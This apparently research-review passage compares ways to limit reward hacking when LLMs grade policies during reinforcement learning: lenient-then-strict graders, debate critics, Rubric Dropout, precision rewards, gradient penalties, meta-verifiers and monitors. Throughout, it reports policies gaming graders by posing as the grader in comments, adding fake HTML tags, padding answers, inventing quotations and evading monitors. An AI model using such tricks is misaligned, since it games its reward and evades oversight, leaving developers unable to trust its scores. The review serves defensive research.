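1. For 230 steps, a copy of the starting model compared each solution with a human-written reference solution, which the policy couldn't see. It gave a mark from 1 to 5, and the reward was (mark − 1) / 4. A solution with a mark of 3 earned 0.5.
2. For 500 steps, the policy trained on problems from the same collections, but only a correct final answer earned a reward.

The first grader was lenient about incomplete solutions but not about missing evidence. Its instructions were not to fill in missing steps or correct errors, and to treat a point as absent unless the text directly supported it. Xiang and colleagues argue that the rewards in this stage don't have to measure success accurately, as long as they encourage useful approaches.

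They also tested a version in which the grader marks the solution after each section. Each section after the first earns the change in the mark as its reward. If the marks on the reward scale are 0.25, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.25, the second section earns +0.25, the third earns nothing and the fourth earns −0.25. A section that only adds padding therefore gets no reward for the good work before it, but it can still earn reward if the padding raises the grader's mark.

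Xiang and colleagues compared starting with partial credit to using the correct-answer reward in both stages. Starting with partial credit produced a better model at the end of the first stage and a better starting point for the second. It also worked better than fine-tuning on the reference solutions or self-distillation, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information. The model was more likely to solve a problem, both in a single attempt and within several attempts, and its attempts became more varied.

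This is the most direct evidence that a lenient LLM grader can prepare a policy for stricter training. However, some of the benefit may have come from extra information rather than leniency, because the lenient grader had full reference solutions while the correct-answer reward used only the final answers. A strict grader with access to the same references would have been a fairer comparison.

The second stage also differs from the proposed scheme by comparing final answers instead of using a strict LLM grader. The comparison gives no credit for persuasive writing, so it would have stopped rewarding any flattery the policy had learned to use on the lenient grader. A strict LLM grader might have continued to reward it.

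### CLARity: making the reasoning easier to check

In *CLARity*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained in stages for another reason. They wanted to train models on multiple-choice questions in law and medicine without damaging the models' reasoning. In a pilot run on legal questions that rewarded only correct answers, accuracy rose, but so did the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted their final answer, from 7% to 31%.

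The first stage used 500 questions and lasted about 15 steps. A program rewarded the policy for discussing the options one at a time, whether or not it chose the right ones. In the second stage, the policy no longer had to follow that layout. An LLM, Qwen2.5-7B, identified which options the policy's reasoning endorsed, and the policy lost reward if these didn't match its final answer. The policy also earned a reward for selecting exactly the correct options, but nothing for a partly correct selection.

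The table shows averages across law and medicine for policies with 7 billion parameters. A separate model, DeepSeek-V3, judged whether the reasoning agreed with the answer.

| Training | Correct answer | Reasoning agrees with answer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 90.5% | 35.5% |
| Reward for correct answers | 61.1% | 75.3% | 51.4% |
| Reward only if Qwen2.5-7B finds no error | 57.8% | 82.3% | 51.1% |
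| Two stages | 59.3% | 91.6% | 56.0% |
| Two stages, with easy questions made harder | 61.3% | 91.8% | 58.9% |

The two-stage method made the reasoning much more consistent without losing much accuracy. Most of the gain could have come from the consistency check in the second stage, so Lin and colleagues also trained a model without the first stage. Its responses became much shorter, and an LLM judge rated them considerably lower. Lin and colleagues think the model learned to reason superficially because the checker was then less likely to find a contradiction.

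The first stage was useful because it taught the policy to state its judgments clearly enough for the later grader to check them. It was not a looser version of the second stage. A developer could try something similar with proofs by first rewarding clearly separated steps. This carries a risk, since MiniMax's M2 model adopted numbered headings while false passes became more common.

The layout that discussed each option separately did not become permanent in Lin and colleagues' run. Once the policy was free to drop it, it did so in a growing share of responses, and then the share levelled off. This is mildly reassuring about habits from an early stage, although 15 steps is a short time for a habit to form.

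The third row of the table shows the risk of strict grading by a weak model. The grader rewarded a response only if it found no error, which is close to the definition of a strict grader. On the combined measure, this worked no better than rewarding correct answers alone, with a higher score in medicine (60.2% against 57.8%) but a lower one in law (42.0% against 45.0%). Lin and colleagues suggest that the 7-billion-parameter grader didn't know enough about the subjects to judge the reasoning.

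Checking consistency takes less knowledge but still requires a capable enough grader. Qwen2.5-7B detected 94% of inconsistencies, compared with 40% for a 1.5-billion-parameter version. Training with the smaller checker led to simpler and more superficial responses.

### QED-Nano: one grader throughout

Qu and colleagues tried to find the best grader before training QED-Nano to write proofs, rather than moving from a loose grader to a strict one during training. They tested five grading prompts on 438 human-marked solutions to 22 problems, using GPT-OSS-20B as the grader.

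GRPO uses how far each solution's mark is from the average for that problem, so their test compared the grader with humans on that difference. They subtracted the problem's average mark from each solution's mark, once with the human marks and once with the grader's. The grader's error was the average difference between the two results. Suppose humans give three proofs 7, 3 and 2 points, and the grader gives them 5, 1 and 0. The differences from the average are +3, −1 and −2 in both cases, so the error is zero even though the grader is two points harsher.

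| Grading prompt | Average error |
|---|---|
| OPC | 1.57 |
| Simple | 1.56 |
| ProofBench | 1.43 |
| GIMO | 1.36 |
| ProofBench Strict | 1.21 |

ProofBench Strict scored highest on this test because its grades more closely matched the differences between the grades humans gave the proofs. A grader can't raise its score on this test just by being harsher. ProofBench Strict scored higher than GIMO, the prompt that lets the grader accept a proof only if every step is justified.

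ProofBench Strict requires the grader to follow a marking scheme and to credit a claim only if the proof justifies it. But it also allows "conservative partial credit" for a plausible step that is insufficiently justified, and points for a valid method that differs from the scheme's. It is therefore strict about evidence but can still give different marks to two incomplete proofs. Xiang and colleagues' first-stage grader and MiniMax's M3 grader do both as well.

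Qu and colleagues also compared grader models on solutions to their training problems, using Gemini 3 Pro's marks as the standard. GPT-OSS-20B had an error of 1.19 and GPT-OSS-120B had 1.16, so they chose the smaller model for its speed. Giving the smaller model a reference solution raised its error to 1.26. They did not train a policy with each prompt or grader, so these results don't show which would have resisted hacking best.

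There was little need for a loose stage in this training run because other steps ensured that some proofs would earn reward. The policy was fine-tuned on 7,500 responses from DeepSeekMath-V2, and problems that the original model never solved or solved at least 70% of the time were removed. In early experiments with 16 attempts per problem, only 2–3% of problems had no successful attempt.

| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | AnswerBench |
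|---|---|---|---|
| Original 4B model | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After fine-tuning | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |

Reinforcement learning with a single grader clearly helped on two of the three benchmarks. On the third, IMO-ProofBench, the change was well within the variation between repeated tests. The reinforcement learning also trained the model to work in several rounds, each starting from a summary of its progress written by another model, so the gains can't be attributed to the grader alone. SU-01 scored higher on IMO-ProofBench, at 57.6 overall, but it is a much larger model and a different version of Gemini marked its proofs, so comparing the two scores doesn't show whether changing graders is better.

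An experienced evaluator on Qu and colleagues' team read a sample of the proofs for signs of hacking, found no clear evidence of it, and mostly agreed with the marks given by Gemini 3 Pro. In one case, the evaluator rejected a long calculation with an algebraic error and several gaps, although Gemini 3 Pro had scored it much higher. Gemini 3 Pro had written the marking schemes used in training but had not graded the policy's proofs there. The check is therefore evidence that the proofs were generally sound, but it doesn't show how often GPT-OSS-20B had passed bad proofs during training.

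### When strict grading from the start works

Grading each criterion strictly can still leave plenty of differences between answers' scores. In the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), an LLM grades an agent's research reports against a rubric and gives no credit for a criterion that is only partly met. The developers chose this rule because strong LLM graders agreed less with each other, and with human experts, about whether a criterion was "partially satisfied". They also wanted to avoid rewarding the agent for low-quality work.

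A grader can be strict about each criterion while the total reward still reflects partial progress, because a report that fully meets six of ten criteria can earn more than one that meets four. Strict grading of each criterion is therefore compatible with the partial credit in QED-Nano. It also removes one of the main reasons for a loose first stage, provided that a weak policy can fully meet at least some of the criteria.

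Strict grading works much worse when a single pass-or-fail verdict decides the reward and the policy has a safe alternative to answering. Yue and Vance trained policies from the start with a majority vote of five graders, set to accept only 35% of the untrained policies' answers. On new PopQA questions, the two policies answered correctly only 32% and 35% of the time, almost never answered incorrectly, and said "I don't know" to about two thirds of the questions.

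With half credit for "I don't know", they scored 65.5 and 67.6 out of 100. Compared with the untrained models, Qwen gained at most about 2 points and Llama lost at least 13. This trial used a strict majority vote throughout training, but on short factual questions. A policy that must always write a proof can't protect its score by answering "I don't know".

### An experiment that would test the order

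None of these runs compared loose-then-strict grading with the reverse order. The closest comparison is in Wang, Li and Cheng's code-writing experiments, which used one rule early in training and another later to divide the credit for a program among its words. Reversing the order of the two rules gave worse results than using either alone. Order mattered in that case, but the rules determined which words received credit, not how strictly a grader judged the program.

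A decisive experiment would train copies of the same policy in four ways. One group of runs would use the loose grader for the first half of training and the strict grader for the second. The other groups would each answer a different question when compared with it:

| Comparison group | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Strict throughout | Whether the loose start helps |
| Loose throughout | Whether the strict finish helps |
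| Strict, then loose | Whether the order matters when both graders get equal time |

The two graders should be the same LLM with different instructions, and should see the same rubrics and reference solutions. Otherwise a benefit from better information could be mistaken for a benefit from leniency, a possibility that Xiang and colleagues' comparison doesn't rule out.

Each run should also use the same number of gradings. In the proposed scheme, the loose grader judges each answer once and the strict grader judges it five times, so a run graded strictly throughout would need five times as many gradings as one graded loosely. Giving the loose runs five times as many steps would equalise the number of gradings but also give those runs far more training. It is simpler to take a majority vote of five gradings in every run and change only the grader's instructions. Extra runs could then test the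 effect of the vote by replacing it with a single strict grading, or with the unanimity rule applied to the same five gradings.

Any change of grader might help by giving the policy less time to exploit one target, so strict-then-loose training is an important control. If it beat training with either grader alone by as much as loose-then-strict training did, the change itself would be the likely cause. Motwani and colleagues, who added a new criterion every 100 steps, got similar results with several orders of the criteria.

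The experiment should include a harder and an easier set of problems. The strict grader might pass 2% of the policy's first answers on the harder set and 20% on the easier one. If starting with a loose grader helps because it supplies a missing signal, it should help much more on the harder set. All the runs that change graders should switch at the same preset step, so that a difference in timing can't explain the result.

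A reference panel of graders from several companies should score all the runs without affecting their rewards. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of newly earned credit that the whole panel rejects. That measure would show whether a strict second stage stops hacking that began under the loose grader or only lowers the training score. The panel's scores would also show whether a policy peaks early and then declines.

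The panel could be fooled as well, so human experts should mark a sample of the proofs without knowing which training produced them. Some problems could also have numerical answers that are withheld from the training grader. Accuracy on those problems would be a check that doesn't depend on an LLM's assessment of the writing.

If the results of repeated runs of the same training have a standard deviation of 2 points, the experiment would need about eight runs per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. That makes 32 runs for each level of difficulty. With 256 answers per step, 400 steps and five gradings per answer, training alone would need about 16 million gradings per level, which may be one reason why nobody has published such an experiment.

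A developer who can run only two groups should use the harder problems to compare loose-then-strict grading with strict grading throughout. The strict grader provides the least signal on those problems, so if a loose start doesn't help there, there is little reason to expect it to help on easier ones.

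## Do other defences work better than changing the grader's strictness?

Several other defences have raised true reward in tests, but none of those tests compared them with the same grader given stricter instructions. A developer can still compare the defences by the failure each addresses. In Wang and colleagues' terms, a majority vote of graders reduces noise, and strict instructions reduce the bias towards crediting incomplete work. Neither helps much if the rubric rewards the wrong things, or if the policy becomes so much better than the grader that the grader can't find its mistakes.

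### Debate: a critic argues against each answer

In debate training, a second model criticises the policy's answer before the grader decides. Google DeepMind tested this on competition mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Each training step has four parts:

1. The policy writes a solution.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, acts as the critic and writes a short critique.
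3. A weaker model, the grader, reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. The policy's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight verdicts accept the solution, the policy earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

The solutions and critiques both update the same model. According to the team's summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, only the policy's first answer is useful after training. A misleading critique therefore matters only if it distorts the reward.

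The policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the grader was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The grader could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the experiment shows what happens when a policy becomes better than its grader at solving the problems.

Without a critic, the grader's score kept rising while the policy's accuracy peaked and then fell. The policy learned to add comments posing as the grader or the critic, and about 90% of its answers contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The grader's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. These runs also averaged eight verdicts per answer, so repeated grading alone did not prevent hacking.

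With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the peak was higher:

| Reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Grader alone | 72.6% |
| Grader with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed 45% of the gap between training with the grader alone and training with the answer key. The two-point gain is modest, but keeping performance near its peak is valuable because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training. The results pool three runs without the critic and four with it, but only one run used the answer key.

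The team also weakened the grader by turning off its reasoning and limiting its output to fewer than 50 words. The policy fooled this weaker grader sooner than the normal one. Adding a critique helped, and letting the policy reply to the critique helped more, raising accuracy almost to the level of the normal grader with a critique. With the normal grader, letting the policy reply made no difference.

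The main weakness is that the critic can also learn to fool the grader. In early runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle error. Even with a limit, the critic used bold type and capital letters, and it invented quotations against the weakened grader. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to object anyway because it got more reward when the grader rejected them. Adding such a critic to a strict grader could cause many false rejections.

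Debate also slows training. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter and used about half of each batch to train the critic. A critic that stayed fixed while the policy trained worked no better than having no critic.

Two simpler changes made hacking worse. Policies fooled the grader faster when it compared two solutions than when it judged one at a time, although Motwani and colleagues had found pairwise comparison helpful for stories. Asking the policy for short, numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made accuracy decline faster. This is evidence against first rewarding clearly separated steps to make proofs easier to grade.

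A staged scheme could include debate by adding the critic only in the strict stage, once the policy is good enough to find real errors. The DeepMind team used the critic from the start and so did not test this order.

### Hiding part of the rubric

A rubric that never changes gives the policy a fixed target. If the grader passes any answer with headings as "well organised", headings earn that credit at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ignores a new random share of the criteria at each training step. It uses the same remaining criteria for every answer in a group, so the rewards stay comparable. The method needs no extra grading because the grader already marks all the criteria at once.

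On average, dropout doesn't favour one kind of improvement over another. If the program drops each criterion with probability f, every answer's average lead over its group shrinks to 1 − f times its original size. But the lead also becomes noisier, and the amount of noise depends on how many criteria contribute to it:

variance of the lead = f(1 − f) × sum of the squared contributions from each criterion

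Suppose two answers each lead their group by 4 points. The first owes its lead to a single criterion, and the second to four criteria worth a point each. If f is 0.5, both lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. A trick that satisfies a single criterion therefore gets less consistent reinforcement than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

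They trained models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the models' answers to questions from other benchmarks. The table shows the results for the largest model. The last two columns are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Benchmark | Criteria dropped | Best score | Late score | Criteria that only GPT-4o-mini passed |
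|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% |
| HealthBench-Hard | About half | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% |
| ResearchQA | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| ResearchQA | About half | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 points without it. Dropping 20% to 50% of the criteria led to higher medical scores late in training than using the full rubric, while dropping 60% led to slightly lower ones, perhaps because the remaining criteria left out too much.

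The medical gains could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues repeated only one setting, the 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions. With about half the criteria dropped, the model's late score was 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The 7-point gain on ResearchQA is harder to attribute to chance, although it comes from a single pair of runs.

Rubrics often state the same requirement twice in different words. If the program drops each copy half the time, both copies are absent only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tested a version called Block Dropout, which groups similar criteria and drops them together. Late scores were 0.8 to 2.8 points higher with Block Dropout than with ordinary dropout in all six reported comparisons. However, in the repeated setting, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher in the earlier pair of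 runs.

They also tried giving more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differed most. The HealthBench-Hard score late in training fell to 27.0, below the 28.2 with fixed weights, possibly because the new weighting put the most pressure on the criteria that the policy was learning to exploit.

Rubric Dropout can work with a loose or strict grader if the grader marks many criteria separately, so it can't be used when a proof gets a single pass-or-fail verdict. It also shouldn't help much against a bias that affects every criterion, such as a preference for confident writing, because the remaining criteria would still have that bias. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes the complementary approach of repairing faults in the rubric before training starts.

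### Rewarding precision as well as coverage

Strict grading can't fix a rubric that mostly rewards including things. The medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a strong grader covered more of the rubric, but its answers became longer and less accurate. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, addressed this problem by adding a measure of *precision*, the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct. Their method works as follows:

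1. A model splits the answer into sentences and discards greetings and headings.
2. The grader decides which sentences address each criterion. Every criterion has one credit to share equally among them, so three sentences that address the same criterion get a third each.
3. The grader chooses a minimum credit, and any sentence that reaches it counts as necessary.
4. The grader separately checks whether each sentence is factually correct.

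The reward combines precision, P, with the weighted share of the rubric that the answer covers, R:

reward = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

A β above 1 gives more weight to coverage than to precision. At β = 1, a longer answer that covers 75% of the rubric with 30% precision earns 0.43, while a shorter answer with 50% coverage and 80% precision earns 0.62. If the reward measured coverage alone, the longer answer would score higher.

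Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions and had GPT-5.4 evaluate the results. The table gives length relative to the untrained model's answers.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Win rate against the untrained model | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 1.0 |
| Coverage | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 3.8 |
| Coverage, with two added criteria | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3% | 3.5 |
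| Overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4% | 1.5 |
| Coverage and precision (β = 1) | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 1.5 |

The precision term kept about three quarters of the gain in coverage while making the answers much shorter. The two criteria added in the third row, for necessary and factually correct content, barely helped. A single verdict on the whole answer may give the policy little incentive to remove any particular sentence.

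On HealthBench, adding precision raised the win rate from 7.1% to 74.1% with almost no loss of coverage. For a policy trained on science questions with β = 1.25, the win rate on ResearchQA rose from 16.1% to 67.1%, but coverage fell from 64.4 to 58.9.

The win rates depend heavily on the instructions given to GPT-5.4. Under a different set, the full method's medical win rate rose from 68.0% to 84.8%, while that of a simpler variant rose from 20.7% to 88.6%. The policies trained with precision still beat the untrained model, but their ranking is unreliable. Ryu and colleagues did not report results for the coverage-only reward under the second set of instructions.

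A result from Arunkumar and colleagues supports the precision term without relying on an LLM's preferences. One of the models that learned to pad its explanations was rewarded only for recall, meaning it was rewarded for citing the features that decided a case, no matter how many others it cited. The average number of features it cited rose from 6.1 to 7.4 out of ten, and its recall score on new cases ended at 0.974, far above its true reward.

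The precision reward requires more grading, and some of the judgments are hard. The grader's judgments of which sentences were necessary correlated at only 0.53 with the majority judgment of three leading models, compared with 0.70 for factual correctness. The policy could also learn to write false sentences that the grader marks as correct.

A staged version could start with a higher β and lower it during training, so that the policy first learns what to include and later what to leave out. In separate medical runs, β = 1.25 gave more coverage and less precision than β = 1. Raising β to 2 lowered precision further without increasing coverage, so a very high starting value may not help.

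### Avoiding narrow peaks in the reward

Developers often limit reward hacking by penalising the policy for drifting from the starting model. This KL penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two models' word probabilities differ. The penalty also restricts what the policy can learn. Liu and colleagues tested four strengths of the penalty with their largest non-reasoning grader, and the policy hacked the grader in much the same way each time.

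Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead penalised training for moving towards a sharp peak in the reward. Their idea is that an exploit such as strange formatting often works only in a narrow range, so a small change to the policy's parameters loses much of the reward. Training therefore maximises

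average score − γ × (size of the gradient)²

The gradient measures how steeply the average score changes as the parameters change, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the penalty's effect, the program calculates the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, and recalculates it using the same answers. This adds little time because generating the answers takes up most of each step. In one mathematics run, generating answers took 7.4 seconds per step, while updating the policy took 0.15 seconds with the penalty and 0.06 seconds without it.

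Ackermann and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K. In some runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter LLM was given the correct answer and graded each model answer from 1 to 5. In others, a rule compared each model answer with the answer key. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

| Penalty | 0.5B model, LLM grader | 0.5B model, answer key | 1.5B model, LLM grader | 1.5B model, answer key |
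|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| None | 20.7% | 52.1% | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 44.2% | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0% | 56.2% | 67.8% | 75.7% |

Without a penalty, the policy learned to confuse the LLM grader with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The gradient penalty helped far more with the LLM grader than with the answer key, which suggests that it reduced hacking. It did not fully make up for the weak grader. With the penalty used in both cases, accuracy was still 15 and 8 points lower with the LLM grader than with the answer key.

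The KL penalty helped the larger model a lot here but didn't help in Liu and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because the exploits were of different types. The penalty discourages answers full of brackets and invented tags because they are very different from the starting model's normal writing. A fluent exploit can stay closer to that writing and so be penalised less.

Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favour an error that isn't on a sharp peak. Writing long answers may be such an error, because it can earn undeserved credit on many prompts and can survive a small change to the policy. Their mathematical argument also assumes that outputs vary continuously, but a language model chooses discrete words.

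The gradient penalty doesn't change the grades, so a developer could use it during both the loose and the strict stage. In the runs without a penalty, the gradient grew as hacking began. A developer could therefore treat a sudden rise as a signal to switch graders, but might miss hacking that doesn't involve a sharp peak.

### Training the grader to find real faults

For DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues improved the grader itself and kept updating it as the policy improved. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the grader's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and theirs. A grader could therefore get full reward for rejecting a bad proof even if the fault it cited did not exist.

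To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues trained a second model, a *meta-verifier*, to check whether the faults in the grader's analysis were real and justified its score. They then multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. A grader that correctly scored a proof 0 but invented the fault would receive no reward if the meta-verifier detected this. On held-out proofs, the average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the proof scores, which served as the policy's reward, were no more accurate than before.

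Better analyses were useful in other ways. Shao and colleagues also trained the policy to assess its own proofs, using the reward

0.76 × score of the proof + 0.24 × score of the self-assessment

A policy that submits a worthless proof earns 0 if it claims the proof is perfect and 0.24 if it accurately describes the flaws. Claiming correctness, which many policies have done to fool graders, therefore earns less than an honest assessment.

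The meta-verifier also helped the team label new proofs that the current grader found difficult:

1. The grader analyses each proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a fault several times, and a majority of the checks must confirm it.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score hold up, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault holds up, it gets 1.
4. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

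These labels train the next version of the grader. A proof can fail because of a few confirmed analyses even if most analyses find nothing wrong, so the process is stricter than a majority vote. The confirmation step also offers some protection against baseless objections. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and the team reports that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment.

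The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. Experts assessed the proofs, but the model used a large search to find them. Shao and colleagues don't report a comparison with a fixed grader, so their results don't show how much retraining the grader helped.

Kong and colleagues also used a meta-verifier to train their proof grader. Under its unanimity rule, the grader outperformed GPT-5.5 on held-out proofs, but this test did not involve a policy trained against the grader.

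Training the policy and the grader together introduces another risk. *V1* (2026), which trains one model to write code and compare solutions, warns that the model can start producing empty solutions, which would earn it reward as a grader because they are easy to grade correctly.

A trained grader fits easily into the strict stage, where SU-01 used DeepSeekMath-V2. But building one from scratch is expensive because experts have to score both proofs and analyses.

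### Monitors that flag hacked answers

A developer can also add a monitor that looks for signs of hacking, then penalise or discard the answers it flags. The monitor may be another LLM or a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activity. A monitor that affects the reward is in effect another grader, so the policy can learn to fool it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that policies often learned to evade simple monitors. A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work. Staying reliable as the policy changed mattered more, as did making errors with no pattern that the policy could learn. Strong or frequent penalties suppressed more hacking but also gave the policy more incentive to evade the monitor.

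### Choosing between the defences

| Defence | What it needs | Main failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Several gradings per answer | Noise |
| Strict instructions | Testing on the task | Bias towards incomplete work |
| Rubric Dropout | Many separate criteria | Bias in individual criteria |
| Precision reward | Sentence-level grading | Bias towards longer answers |
| Gradient penalty | A second gradient calculation | Exploits that depend on narrow conditions |
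| Debate | Critiques and longer training | A policy that outgrows its grader |
| Retrained grader | Expert scores, repeated grader training | A policy that outgrows its grader |

The reported gains can't be used to rank these methods. The debate study measured correct final answers to competition problems, while the gradient study used much easier problems and far smaller models. The Rubric Dropout and precision reward studies both used medical rubrics from the same collection, but their policies, training graders and reference graders differed. One study reported rubric scores and the other mainly reported preferences between answers, so a 7-point gain in rubric score can't be compared directly with a 65-point gain in win rate.

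Replacing a weak grader may reduce undeserved credit more than Rubric Dropout does. By the end of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the strong grader's share of undeserved new credit was less than a third of GPT-4o-mini's. In Yang and colleagues' medical runs, Rubric Dropout reduced GPT-4o-mini's undeserved passes by less than a tenth. The studies count undeserved credit differently and use different reference graders, but the gap is large enough to make a better grader the more promising change to try first.

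A better grader would not solve the problem that the precision reward addresses, which persisted in Mahmoud and colleagues' strong-grader run. For a task with a similar rubric, a developer would have reason to add precision to the reward whether the grader was loose or strict.
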